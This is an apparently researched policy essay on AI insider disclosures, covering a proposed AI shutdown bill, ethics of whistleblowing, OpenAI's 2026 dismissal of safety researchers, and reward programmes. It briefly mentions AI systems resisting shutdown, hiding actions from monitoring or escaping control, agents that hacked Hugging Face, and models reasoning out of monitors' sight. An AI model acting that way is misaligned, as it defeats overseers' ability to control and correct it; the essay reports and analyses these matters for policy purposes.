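On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government explicit power to order shutdowns of AI systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill as one of several responses in Congress to a month of AI security scares. The sponsors say it would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce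 Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order action after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include cases where a system resists a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring, escapes its developer's control, or unintentionally kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The rules would normally apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from systems that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

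The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

The bill would not require anyone to publish a shutdown order. The company would have to tell users "to the extent practicable" about the order and how it might affect them, but not why the government had issued it. An order to shut down a chatbot with millions of users would become public almost at once, but an order for a model used by only a few agencies, as in the classified version of C, might not. The Secretary would have to report the reasons to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline and does not require a public version. The bill would also exempt non-public information that companies submit from the Freedom of Information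 Act and state records laws.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records for later investigators, so it could not lawfully respond to a shutdown order by deleting the evidence.

The bill would probably not have applied to Fable 5, because finding a jailbreak does not clearly count as any of the incidents it covers. The bill also leaves export controls in place, so the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June.

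## Telling a leak from whistleblowing, and when either is justified

A disclosure can be both a leak and whistleblowing, and neither label settles whether the insider was right to speak. Philosophers have given several answers, mostly with engineers and government officials in mind, and they disagree about what insiders owe their employers, the public and the state.

### De George on preventing harm

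Richard De George's *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981) balances an employee's obligations to the employer against the duty to prevent serious harm to other people. De George concludes that an employee may go public when three conditions hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the concern to a superior.
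3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has tried every other route inside the company, up to the board of directors.

The employee must go public if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and good reason to think that publicity will prevent the harm. De George's example was the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit the car from behind. He concluded that Ford's engineers had not been obliged to go public.

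Under the evidence condition, an engineer who sees warning signs but cannot open the test files has no duty to speak, even if an outside inspector could easily find the proof. A company could free most of its staff from the duty just by restricting access to files, which OpenAI did with "information tenting".

### Davis on complicity

Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George's conditions fit few real whistleblowers. Many expose fraud or cover-ups that physically injure nobody. They seldom prevent the harm they report, and they usually suffer badly for speaking up. People don't normally have a duty to make such large sacrifices for strangers.

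Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. Insiders must speak, in his view, to avoid taking part in a wrong. The duty applies when:

- the information comes from the insider's voluntary work for a legitimate organisation;
- the insider believes the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
- the insider believes that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they reveal it;
- both beliefs are justified and true.

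This explains the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger and testified about it after the shuttle exploded. Boisjoly could no longer save the crew, but by staying silent he would have helped his employer mislead investigators.

Davis's argument works less well for people who are not involved. An accountant who finds proof by chance that a model is dangerous has not contributed to the danger, and so has no duty to warn anyone under Davis's conditions. An engineer who quits quietly also seems to escape the duty, even though the model's users are no safer.

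### Bok on loyalty and accusation

In *Secrets* (1982), Sissela Bok doesn't presume that secrecy is wrong, because people need some control over what others know about them. But she thinks secrecy needs a stronger justification when the people keeping the secret have power over others.

Bok says whistleblowing combines dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation. As dissenters, whistleblowers should check their facts and ask whether the public benefits from knowing. Because they breach loyalty, they should try internal routes first, unless there is no time or the people in charge would silence them. Because they accuse someone, they should be fair to that person and preferably speak under their own names. Bok also limits whistleblowing to present or imminent dangers, because few people respond to alarms about remote risks, which are also hard to blame on anyone in particular.

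In *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty* (1985), Ronald Duska rejected the idea that employees owe loyalty to their company. Loyalty makes sense between people who make sacrifices for each other, Duska argued, but a company exists to make money and would dismiss an employee who stopped being useful. If Duska is right, whistleblowers aren't being disloyal, though they may still have broken a promise of confidentiality.

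### Sagar and Delmas on state secrets

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), a book about officials who disclose classified information, Rahul Sagar argues that democracies need some secrets, but that officials can use secrecy to hide abuses. Judges and legislators often fail to catch these abuses, partly because they depend on the government for information. Unauthorised disclosures are therefore a valuable check, but leakers are unelected and some have selfish or partisan motives. Sagar thinks a disclosure is justified only if it reveals a serious abuse of public authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence and does not put public safety at disproportionate risk. He also thinks officials should reveal no more than necessary, and identify themselves so that the public can judge their motives.

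An official who meets the last condition may go to prison, so the most serious abuses could stay hidden because nobody is brave enough to disclose them under their own name. Sagar recognises that fear of retaliation will keep many officials anonymous.

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), Candice Delmas calls unauthorised disclosure "political vigilantism" because the official takes over a decision about secrecy that belongs to the state. She argues that it can still be justified if the official acts with suitable restraint and reveals something the public ought to know and debate. This could include lawful government conduct, such as a secret but legal surveillance programme.

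Delmas's standard covers important cases that Sagar's excludes, but people disagree about what the public ought to know. An official who only thinks a military plan is unwise could leak it and claim that voters should debate it. Restraint would limit the damage, but it would not improve the official's judgement.

### What separates one case from another

Some disclosures reveal wrongdoing and others only danger. A company may test a model carefully and still release it with a serious fault. De George would let an employee warn the public about the fault if managers would not act, but Davis and Sagar look for wrongdoing. The difference often disappears with time, because a company that knows about a danger and leaves users exposed is usually doing wrong.

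The strength of the evidence matters more when the insider accuses someone. An engineer can reasonably tell a safety regulator "I saw this twice and can't explain it", and the regulator can investigate. But the engineer needs much better proof before telling a newspaper that a named manager hid the fault.

Reporting internally gives the company a chance to correct a mistake, including the insider's own, but it also alerts a dishonest manager that someone has noticed. Bok's exceptions seem right here, although an insider who skips internal reporting should be able to say which exception applies.

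Who receives a disclosure affects how much harm it can do. A regulator or an evaluator bound by confidentiality can act on technical details without spreading them, but a reporter may publish them and a rival may use them.

Insiders also often reveal more than they need to. An insider who copies a whole folder has probably not read it all, and may expose customers' data and unrelated research.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

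Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Before they joined, they helped write a 2025 paper urging companies to preserve the "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Safety staff read it to catch misbehaviour. In 2026 the three raised concerns inside OpenAI about possible new model designs that could do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal investigation.

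Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, shared the concern and drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

OpenAI had asked METR to investigate how its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. Korbak, the technical contact, complained internally that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Mother Jones reports that the investigators got six days on site. On 9 September a letter posted by the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI had limited the audit. METR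 had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and the encrypted app Signal.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI then began a leak investigation, in which security staff questioned several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The dismissals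 became public on 1 October.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | Communicating with METR in the wrong way, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was the job, and Korbak tried to follow policies that were still being written. |
| **Balesni** | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Balesni checked with managers, removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets. |
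| **Wang** | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave Wang access for recruiting and did not remove it when asked. Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. |

The researchers say that OpenAI put none of these reasons in writing. Its first public statement, quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi, said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, without linking the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says that each of the three broke policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.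 METR declined to comment for that article. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that it had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it they deny being The Information's source and point out that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumour about a shared "board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them. The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion with outside researchers under clear rules. The three feared that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak.

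OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes the full statement, in which OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and agrees that the industry must keep models monitorable. Zvi points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for the recommendations whether or not it was sincere. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, so the dismissals did not end that relationship. But Zvi reports that the three researchers think the terms for all four outside assessors fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised.

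The public does not know what information OpenAI believes the three mishandled, whether any of it reached someone unauthorised, or who spoke to The Information. Greenblatt denies giving reporters confidential information. The deleted messages might have cleared or incriminated the researchers. Using disappearing messages is, on its own, weak evidence of a leak, and Korbak calls it a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

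OpenAI had an ordinary reason to investigate, because someone had apparently told a reporter about a closely guarded design, and it questioned other employees too. But the three researchers it dismissed were prominent advocates of safety measures that could limit its work, and it has not described any violation in enough detail for outsiders to assess. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its commercial interests, according to Scripps News. He later said part of him hoped the cause was just a badly run investigation, "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The public evidence is consistent with a pretext, an honest overreaction or a real breach.

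By early December, no lawsuit over the dismissals and no court or regulatory finding about them had come to light. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a case about the Hugging Face attack and does not mention the dismissals. The attorney general's office asked anyone with relevant information to contact it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about its incidents, which would make insiders' knowledge more valuable.

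### Can telling an invited evaluator be a leak?

Inviting an outside evaluator authorises only some disclosures. A company that asks an evaluator to study a break-in has not agreed to reveal the design of its next model. An employee who describes that design to the evaluator has made an unauthorised disclosure, even if the evaluator keeps it secret.

An employee could easily leak something to Greenblatt without intending to. Greenblatt was investigating Hugging Face for METR while also campaigning against opaque model designs, so a single conversation could move from one subject to the other. Korbak could properly discuss the agents' logs with him, and Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal, but neither permission would automatically have covered confidential details of Astra.

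If Korbak sent Greenblatt information on Signal that METR was entitled to have, he may have broken a security rule by using the wrong app, but he did not give a secret to the wrong person. A company can discipline staff for creating a security risk, but calling it a leak would be misleading.

The company is also responsible for telling staff what they may share. Under Anthropic's October agreement with METR, employees are to share information except in listed categories, which include model architectures. The three researchers say OpenAI was still developing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation. If they are right, OpenAI should have treated a borderline disclosure as a reason to clarify the rules, at least the first time.

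The researchers say they leaked nothing, and that they raised concerns internally and did authorised work with outsiders. On that account, there was no breach of confidence for De George's or Davis's arguments to justify. If one of them did reveal a secret design, as OpenAI suspected, De George's conditions would be hard to meet. Models that nobody can monitor could be very dangerous, but Balesni's internal campaign had reached senior people and was still under way.

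### Aschenbrenner and Coxon

OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner is the closest precedent. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed him and another safety researcher, Pavel Izmailov, and that it was unclear at the time what either had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had removed sensitive material from the brainstorming note he sent to three outside researchers, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He had earlier sent board members a memo saying that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he said the company told him this memo was why it fired him rather than warning him. OpenAI denied that concerns he raised with the board had led to his departure.

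Aschenbrenner at least knew which document OpenAI objected to, so outsiders could judge whether dismissal was proportionate. The recipients in his case had not been invited to audit the company, so the note is easier to call a leak than Korbak's messages to METR, though a forecast of when human-level AI might arrive seems a minor secret. The memo to the board was an internal report, and every philosopher discussed here who requires internal reporting would have wanted him to send it.

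Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. METR's report on Hugging Face had helped alarm him. Nobody has reported that Coxon released secret documents, and he could draw on information that OpenAI had allowed METR to publish. Within weeks, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman endorsed "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI research so safety work could catch up.

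A public warning that reveals no secrets is not a leak. Bok might not call Coxon's warning whistleblowing either, because it concerned a future catastrophe rather than a particular imminent danger. Insiders have resigned with public warnings before. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes how Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Such warnings let insiders speak without breaking a confidence, but outsiders have to rely on the speaker's judgement. Coxon's would have been less convincing without METR's evidence. An employee who knows of one specific hidden fault, as in test disclosure A, usually cannot warn people about it in such general terms.

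### The accounts applied to A, B and C

The table gives the likely verdicts on the three test disclosures. De George, Davis and Bok apply to the ordinary versions, and Sagar and Delmas to the classified ones.

| | De George | Davis | Bok | Sagar | Delmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: a defect** | Permitted after internal routes fail, and probably required if publicity would help | Required if the company is doing wrong and the engineer's work contributes | Justified as a last resort | Against leaking the agency's report | Probably against leaking the report |
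| **B: a sentience finding** | Not covered, because the model is not part of the public | Possibly required | For a cautious disclosure, against an accusation | Against, unless officials abused their powers | Possibly justified |
| **C: a planned shutdown** | Not justified if routine | No duty | A leak | Against | Against |

The accounts mostly agree on A. The engineer can reproduce the fault, users are in danger now, and the company has not acted. The engineer should describe the fault without explaining how to exploit it. In the classified version, the agency may have had good reasons to protect its report, but the engineer can still warn people using only the company's own finding. That would meet both Delmas's and Sagar's demands for restraint.

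C is also fairly clear. A company may retire a product, and customers' inconvenience does not justify breaking a promise of confidentiality. If a hospital relied on the model for urgent care, the employee would have a reason to press managers to warn the hospital and, if they refused, to warn it privately. In the classified version, revealing the retirement date would expose a weakness in an intelligence agency, and voters would learn little of use.

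The accounts differ most on B. De George wrote about harm to the public, meaning people, so his first condition isn't met if the possible victim is the model, however badly it suffers. One could easily widen the condition to cover any being that can suffer, as most people would for animals, but the researcher would still have no duty to go public, because no available test of sentience would convince every reasonable, impartial observer.

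Davis's conditions could create a duty where De George's do not. The researcher's own experiments may contribute to the suffering, so complicity is easy to establish. If the alleged wrong is the suffering itself, the duty requires that the model can suffer, which nobody can show. But the wrong might instead be recklessness. A company that sees credible signs of suffering and refuses to investigate may act wrongly even if the model feels nothing, just as a driver who speeds past a school acts wrongly even if no child is in the road.

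That argument depends on how likely suffering must be before it matters. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023) that people should give some moral weight to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and suggest one in a thousand as the threshold. By that standard, a company would have to act on many uncertain findings. A sceptic could reply that nobody knows how to estimate such a chance, and that a researcher could use a guess to justify breaking almost any confidence.

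Recklessness is also easier to prove than suffering. The researcher can document that they reported the result, asked for an independent review and were refused. Such evidence supports disclosure to outside experts, and to the public if those experts cannot get the company to respond. The researcher should say only that the model may suffer, and explain the doubts. Blake Lemoine went further at Google when he announced that LaMDA was sentient. Bok's demand for accuracy counts against such an announcement, but not against an honest report of an uncertain result.

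In the classified version, Sagar would want clear and convincing evidence of an abuse of public authority. The researcher can't show to that standard that the model suffers, but might be able to show that secrecy was abused, for example with an email in which an official classifies the result to avoid embarrassment. Delmas would ask whether the public ought to debate the government's use of systems that may suffer. There is a good case that it should, and voters could do so without knowing what the model does for the defence agency or how it works.

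## Why insiders speak, leak or stay silent

An insider with a good reason to speak may still say nothing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Some of the two companies' thousands of other employees presumably had similar worries but did not sign.

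### What an insider weighs

For many insiders, the largest financial risk of speaking out is losing equity, because AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Employees who leave or are fired can also lose shares that have not yet vested.

Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and they hire from one another, so an employee known for talking to reporters can lose the chance to work at most of them. Foreign staff whose visas depend on their jobs may also have to leave the country if they lose those jobs.

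The difficulty of proving retaliation in a legal fight also discourages insiders from speaking. An employer accused of retaliation can give another reason for the dismissal, and the employee has to show that it is false. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff know this.

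Loyalty to colleagues can keep people quiet even if they feel none towards the company. Some employees joined because they thought their employer was more careful than its rivals, and they may fear that a damaging disclosure would mostly help those rivals.

Insiders also ask whether speaking would change anything. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that outside criticism and staff objections have moved AI companies, partly because many people there want to do the right thing and partly because the companies fear losing talent. For example, Anthropic had been privately circulating the text of a federal AI bill, which leaked in autumn 2026. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the language that overrode state laws. But Wiblin doubted that the rewrite would go far enough. Redrafting a bill is also a much smaller concession than withdrawing a model.

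Finally, insiders consider how likely they are to be identified. A leaker is harder to find among 500 people who know a model's retirement date, as in test disclosure C, than among five who have seen a test result.

### Why a leak can look safer than a report

The law usually protects reports to a government agency, and sometimes reports inside the company. It seldom protects disclosures to the press. Yet a reporter can promise to keep a source's name secret and publish within days. A named report, by contrast, creates a record, and a regulator's questions may reveal to the company who complained. A law against retaliation gives employees a claim after they are dismissed, but it doesn't stop a manager from dismissing them.

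A journalist's promise of secrecy protects a source less than it seems to. An opinion column at Townhall notes that American courts can sometimes compel journalists to name confidential sources. A company may also identify the source through its own leak investigation, and the source then usually has no legal protection.

An example with invented figures shows how an insider might compare the two routes. Suppose the engineer in test disclosure A would lose $1.5 million in equity and $500,000 in pay and legal fees if the company found out. Assume that the company dismisses anyone it identifies, and that a successful legal claim restores everything. Then:

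expected cost = chance of identification × total loss × (1 − chance of a legal remedy)

The engineer estimates that an anonymous leak carries a 20% chance of identification and no chance of a remedy, so its expected cost is 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000. The engineer estimates that a named report to a regulator carries a 60% chance that the company learns who made it and a 40% chance of a remedy. Its expected cost is 0.6 × $2 million × 0.6 (the chance of no remedy), or $720,000. Each later row of the table changes one of the starting figures.

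| Change | Anonymous leak | Named report |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $720,000 |
| Equity doubles to $3 million | $700,000 | $1,260,000 |
| Chance of identifying the leaker rises to 50% | $1,000,000 | $720,000 |
| Chance of a remedy after a named report rises to 80% | $400,000 | $240,000 |

More equity makes both routes more expensive but doesn't change which is cheaper. Better leak detection and better legal remedies both make the regulator the cheaper choice. However, better detection raises the engineer's minimum cost of speaking from $400,000 to $720,000, so more people in that position will stay silent, whereas better remedies lower it to $240,000, so fewer will stay silent.

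The example leaves out the possibility that the company would sue an identified leaker. If that added $1 million to the loss, the expected cost of the leak would be $600,000, still less than that of the report. The example also ignores that legal remedies can take years and may not restore everything. The formula treats a 20% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $400,000, but someone with most of a family's wealth in one company's shares would fear the gamble more. In the classified version of A, the leaker could also go to prison, which a sum of money doesn't capture.

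Insiders can report to the SEC anonymously if a lawyer submits the tip, and they may still be eligible for a reward, though they must reveal their identity to the agency before collecting it. This works only if the concern involves a possible violation of securities law.

### Waiting for someone else to speak

When several people know about the same fault, each may hope that a colleague will report it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of n insiders decides whether to speak without knowing what the others will do. Anyone who speaks loses c. If at least one person speaks, all n insiders gain b, which is larger than c, and if nobody speaks, they gain nothing.

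In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, everyone stays silent with the same probability, q, and nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour. This requires each person to be indifferent between the two choices. Speaking is worth b − c for certain. Silence is worth b if at least one of the other n − 1 people speaks, which has probability 1 − q<sup>n−1</sup>. Setting the two equal gives:

b − c = b(1 − q<sup>n−1</sup>), so q = (c/b)<sup>1/(n−1)</sup>

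The chance that all n people stay silent is q<sup>n</sup>, or (c/b)<sup>n/(n−1)</sup>. The table uses a cost equal to 30% of the benefit.

| Insiders who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 30% |

Adding witnesses therefore raises the chance that everyone stays silent, up to a limit of c/b. Reducing the cost of speaking does more good. If that cost falls to 10% of the benefit, the chance that all ten people stay silent drops from 26% to 8%.

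Experiments support only half of this. In a 2017 study by Goeree, Holt and Smith, people played the game for money. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but groups with no volunteer became rarer as group size increased, contrary to the model. The likely reason is that people don't calculate perfectly, so in a large group somebody usually volunteers anyway.

The model also assumes that everyone has the same amount to gain and lose, that they know how many others know, that they can't coordinate, and that one person speaking out is enough. None of these assumptions fits an AI company well. An engineer with a job offer elsewhere risks less than a colleague on a work visa, so the group may have an obvious volunteer. Staff can act together, as the 13 who signed the 2024 letter did. A reporter may want a second source before publishing an anonymous claim.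 Some employees would not see disclosure as a benefit, because they own shares that would fall in value or think the secret is worth keeping.

Restricting access to information, as OpenAI has done with "information tenting", changes both the number of insiders and how much each loses by speaking. Suppose a company cuts the group that knows about a fault from ten people to two. If the loss stayed at 30% of the benefit, the chance of silence would fall from 26% to 9%. But a leak from a group of two is easy to trace, and if that doubled the loss to 60%, the chance of silence would rise to 36%.

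### Rewards for reporting fraud

Governments can offset these costs by paying whistleblowers. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where it orders more than $1 million in sanctions, according to its *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. If the agency collected $20 million because of a tip from an AI company employee, the award would be $2 million to $6 million, enough to cover the engineer's whole loss in the example above. The largest award so far was $279 million, in 2023.

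Few whistleblowers receive an award. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. The average award was about $2.4 million, but there was only one for every 400 tips. That ratio is rough, because awards often come years after the tip. Total awards were well above the previous year's $60 million, but *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still describes the agency as stingy. The SEC also brought 348 enforcement actions in the year, down from 784 three years earlier, which leaves fewer cases that could produce awards.

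On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a smaller programme, the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which pays $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges. It resulted from Directive 26-12, issued on 1 October, in which Colin McDonald, the head of the department's fraud division, told the division's leaders to design incentives for people with credible information about fraud. President Trump told reporters that tipsters could get 1% of the fraud they reported, with no cap and no need for charges. IBTimes UK's *Trump, Vance Offer Americans Potential Cash Rewards for Reporting Fraud* points out that the official rules don't provide for this.

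The programme has little to do with AI, although the Townhall column welcomed the directive as a step towards protecting people who speak out about AI companies. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) limits the programme to health care crimes and fraud against benefits or other schemes run by certain departments, including the Department of War. It might cover an employee whose company knowingly sold hospitals an AI billing tool that invented charges, but it would not cover an engineer who knows that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions. Also, $30,000 would replace only 1.5% of the $2 million loss in the example.

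The programme also excludes some of the people best placed to know about fraud. The directive was meant to encourage even insiders who had taken part in a fraud to come forward, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Fraud Division Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*, but the programme generally pays only those who played little or no part. Directors, officers, and compliance and audit staff are usually ineligible too, with exceptions such as when 120 days have passed since they reported the problem internally, as National Law Review's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Payouts Before Convictions* explains.

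A separate Justice Department programme covers more of what an AI company might do wrong. It pays for tips about corporate crime that lead to forfeitures of more than $1 million. NAVEX's *Analyzing The U.S. Department Of Justice's New Whistleblower Rewards Programs* (2025) lists procurement fraud and sanctions offences among the programme's priorities.

Under these programmes, each of the three test disclosures would need an additional fact before it could earn a reward:

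| Test disclosure | What could make it eligible |
|---|---|
| **A: a defect** | The company told investors it had fixed the fault, or criminally hid the fault when selling the model to the government. |
| **B: a sentience finding** | The company told investors that it had found no such evidence, and the finding would have mattered to them. |
| **C: a planned shutdown** | The company misled investors about how long it would keep selling the model. |

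The SEC also requires a tipster to give the information directly to the agency, according to its *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*, so a newspaper story is not enough. Reporting a dangerous fault that involves no fraud earns no reward. This gives an insider who wants a reward an incentive to look for financial fraud in a safety problem, though they may find none.

### What surveys and past cases show

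There is little direct evidence about AI company staff. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, describes a study that found AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. The study was about speaking up among colleagues, which is much less risky than going to a regulator, so people who won't raise a problem in a meeting seem unlikely to report it outside the company.

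The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The group planned to recruit people in ways that let it verify where they worked, and to publish a report without ranking the companies. Such a survey can reach people who would never speak publicly, but those who answer may be unusually worried or unusually trusting of the group.

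AIWI has also reviewed six AI and technology cases in which the whistleblower's name is public. In each, the whistleblower tried internal channels first and went outside later, and the company changed something. One was a Google researcher who was pushed out after executives blocked a paper her manager had approved. Her case contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit. Six cases are too few to show that disclosure usually works, especially since disclosures that changed nothing are less likely to become known.

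Surveys of other workers are larger. The law firm Outten & Golden polled more than 1,000 Americans for *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026). It found that 22% had seen unethical or illegal conduct at work, a third would not report misconduct because they feared the consequences, and more than 40% didn't know that government whistleblower programmes existed. The firm has a whistleblower practice, so it benefits from publicising these fears. People may also act differently from how they say they would.

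Estimates of how often whistleblowers suffer for reporting depend on how researchers find the cases. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. In a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals. The corporate study covered prominent fraud cases, whereas the survey also included minor reports that never reached a newspaper. An engineer whose disclosure would embarrass a famous AI company probably faces a risk closer to the higher figure.

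Rewards seem to encourage insiders to report wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often lets them share in what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examine cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and similarly conclude that an AI whistleblower programme would work better if it paid whistleblowers, protected them and let them report anonymously. All 30 of their subjects had blown the whistle, however, so the cases provide little evidence about what would persuade someone who had decided not to.

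### Companies' own reporting channels

An insider who trusts the company's own reporting channel may never go to a regulator or a reporter. Outsiders can rarely judge these channels. In 2025 OpenAI was the only major AI developer that had published its whistleblowing policy, which it did after the dispute over its exit agreements. No major developer published figures that year on how well its system worked. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would publish its policy too.

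AIWI rates companies on how open they are about their reporting systems, and warns that a company with a published policy may still handle reports badly. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports, for example, that OpenAI's channel ran through its legal team. The same lawyers would defend the company if an employee later sued, so an engineer might reasonably hesitate to give them the evidence first.

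Many companies also lack an independent person to report to, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored zero for having an executive whose main job is to oversee risk, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure only written commitments, so a company could have a good auditor that its framework doesn't mention, or could fail to keep a commitment that scored well.

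### Leaks that serve the people in charge

Executives and officials also give secrets to reporters, often to their own advantage. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the legal scholar David Pozen argues that the US government prosecutes few leakers partly because its leaders find leaks useful. He uses the word "plant" for a disclosure that leaders approve but disguise as a leak, and readers usually can't tell a plant from a real leak.

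Selective briefing works similarly. In August, for example, a White House official called the AI testing framework unclassified when the public could not read it to check. A company could likewise tell a reporter about the one safety test its model passed and keep the other results confidential.

Since 2000, the SEC's Regulation FD has generally barred listed companies from giving important information to selected investors or analysts before telling the public. The rule doesn't cover press briefings, so an executive in C could still tell a friendly reporter about the shutdown early. Employees who see executives do this without consequences may conclude that the company punishes only unwelcome leaks, and take its confidentiality rules less seriously.

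### What leaks cost

Some leaks do damage. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that information about a company's security systems could help attackers, and that knowledge of how it develops models could help rivals or foreign governments. They cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers suppliers and contractors, so it is weak evidence of how often whistleblowers cause harm, but it shows that a company takes a risk whenever it gives more people access, even if they all mean well.

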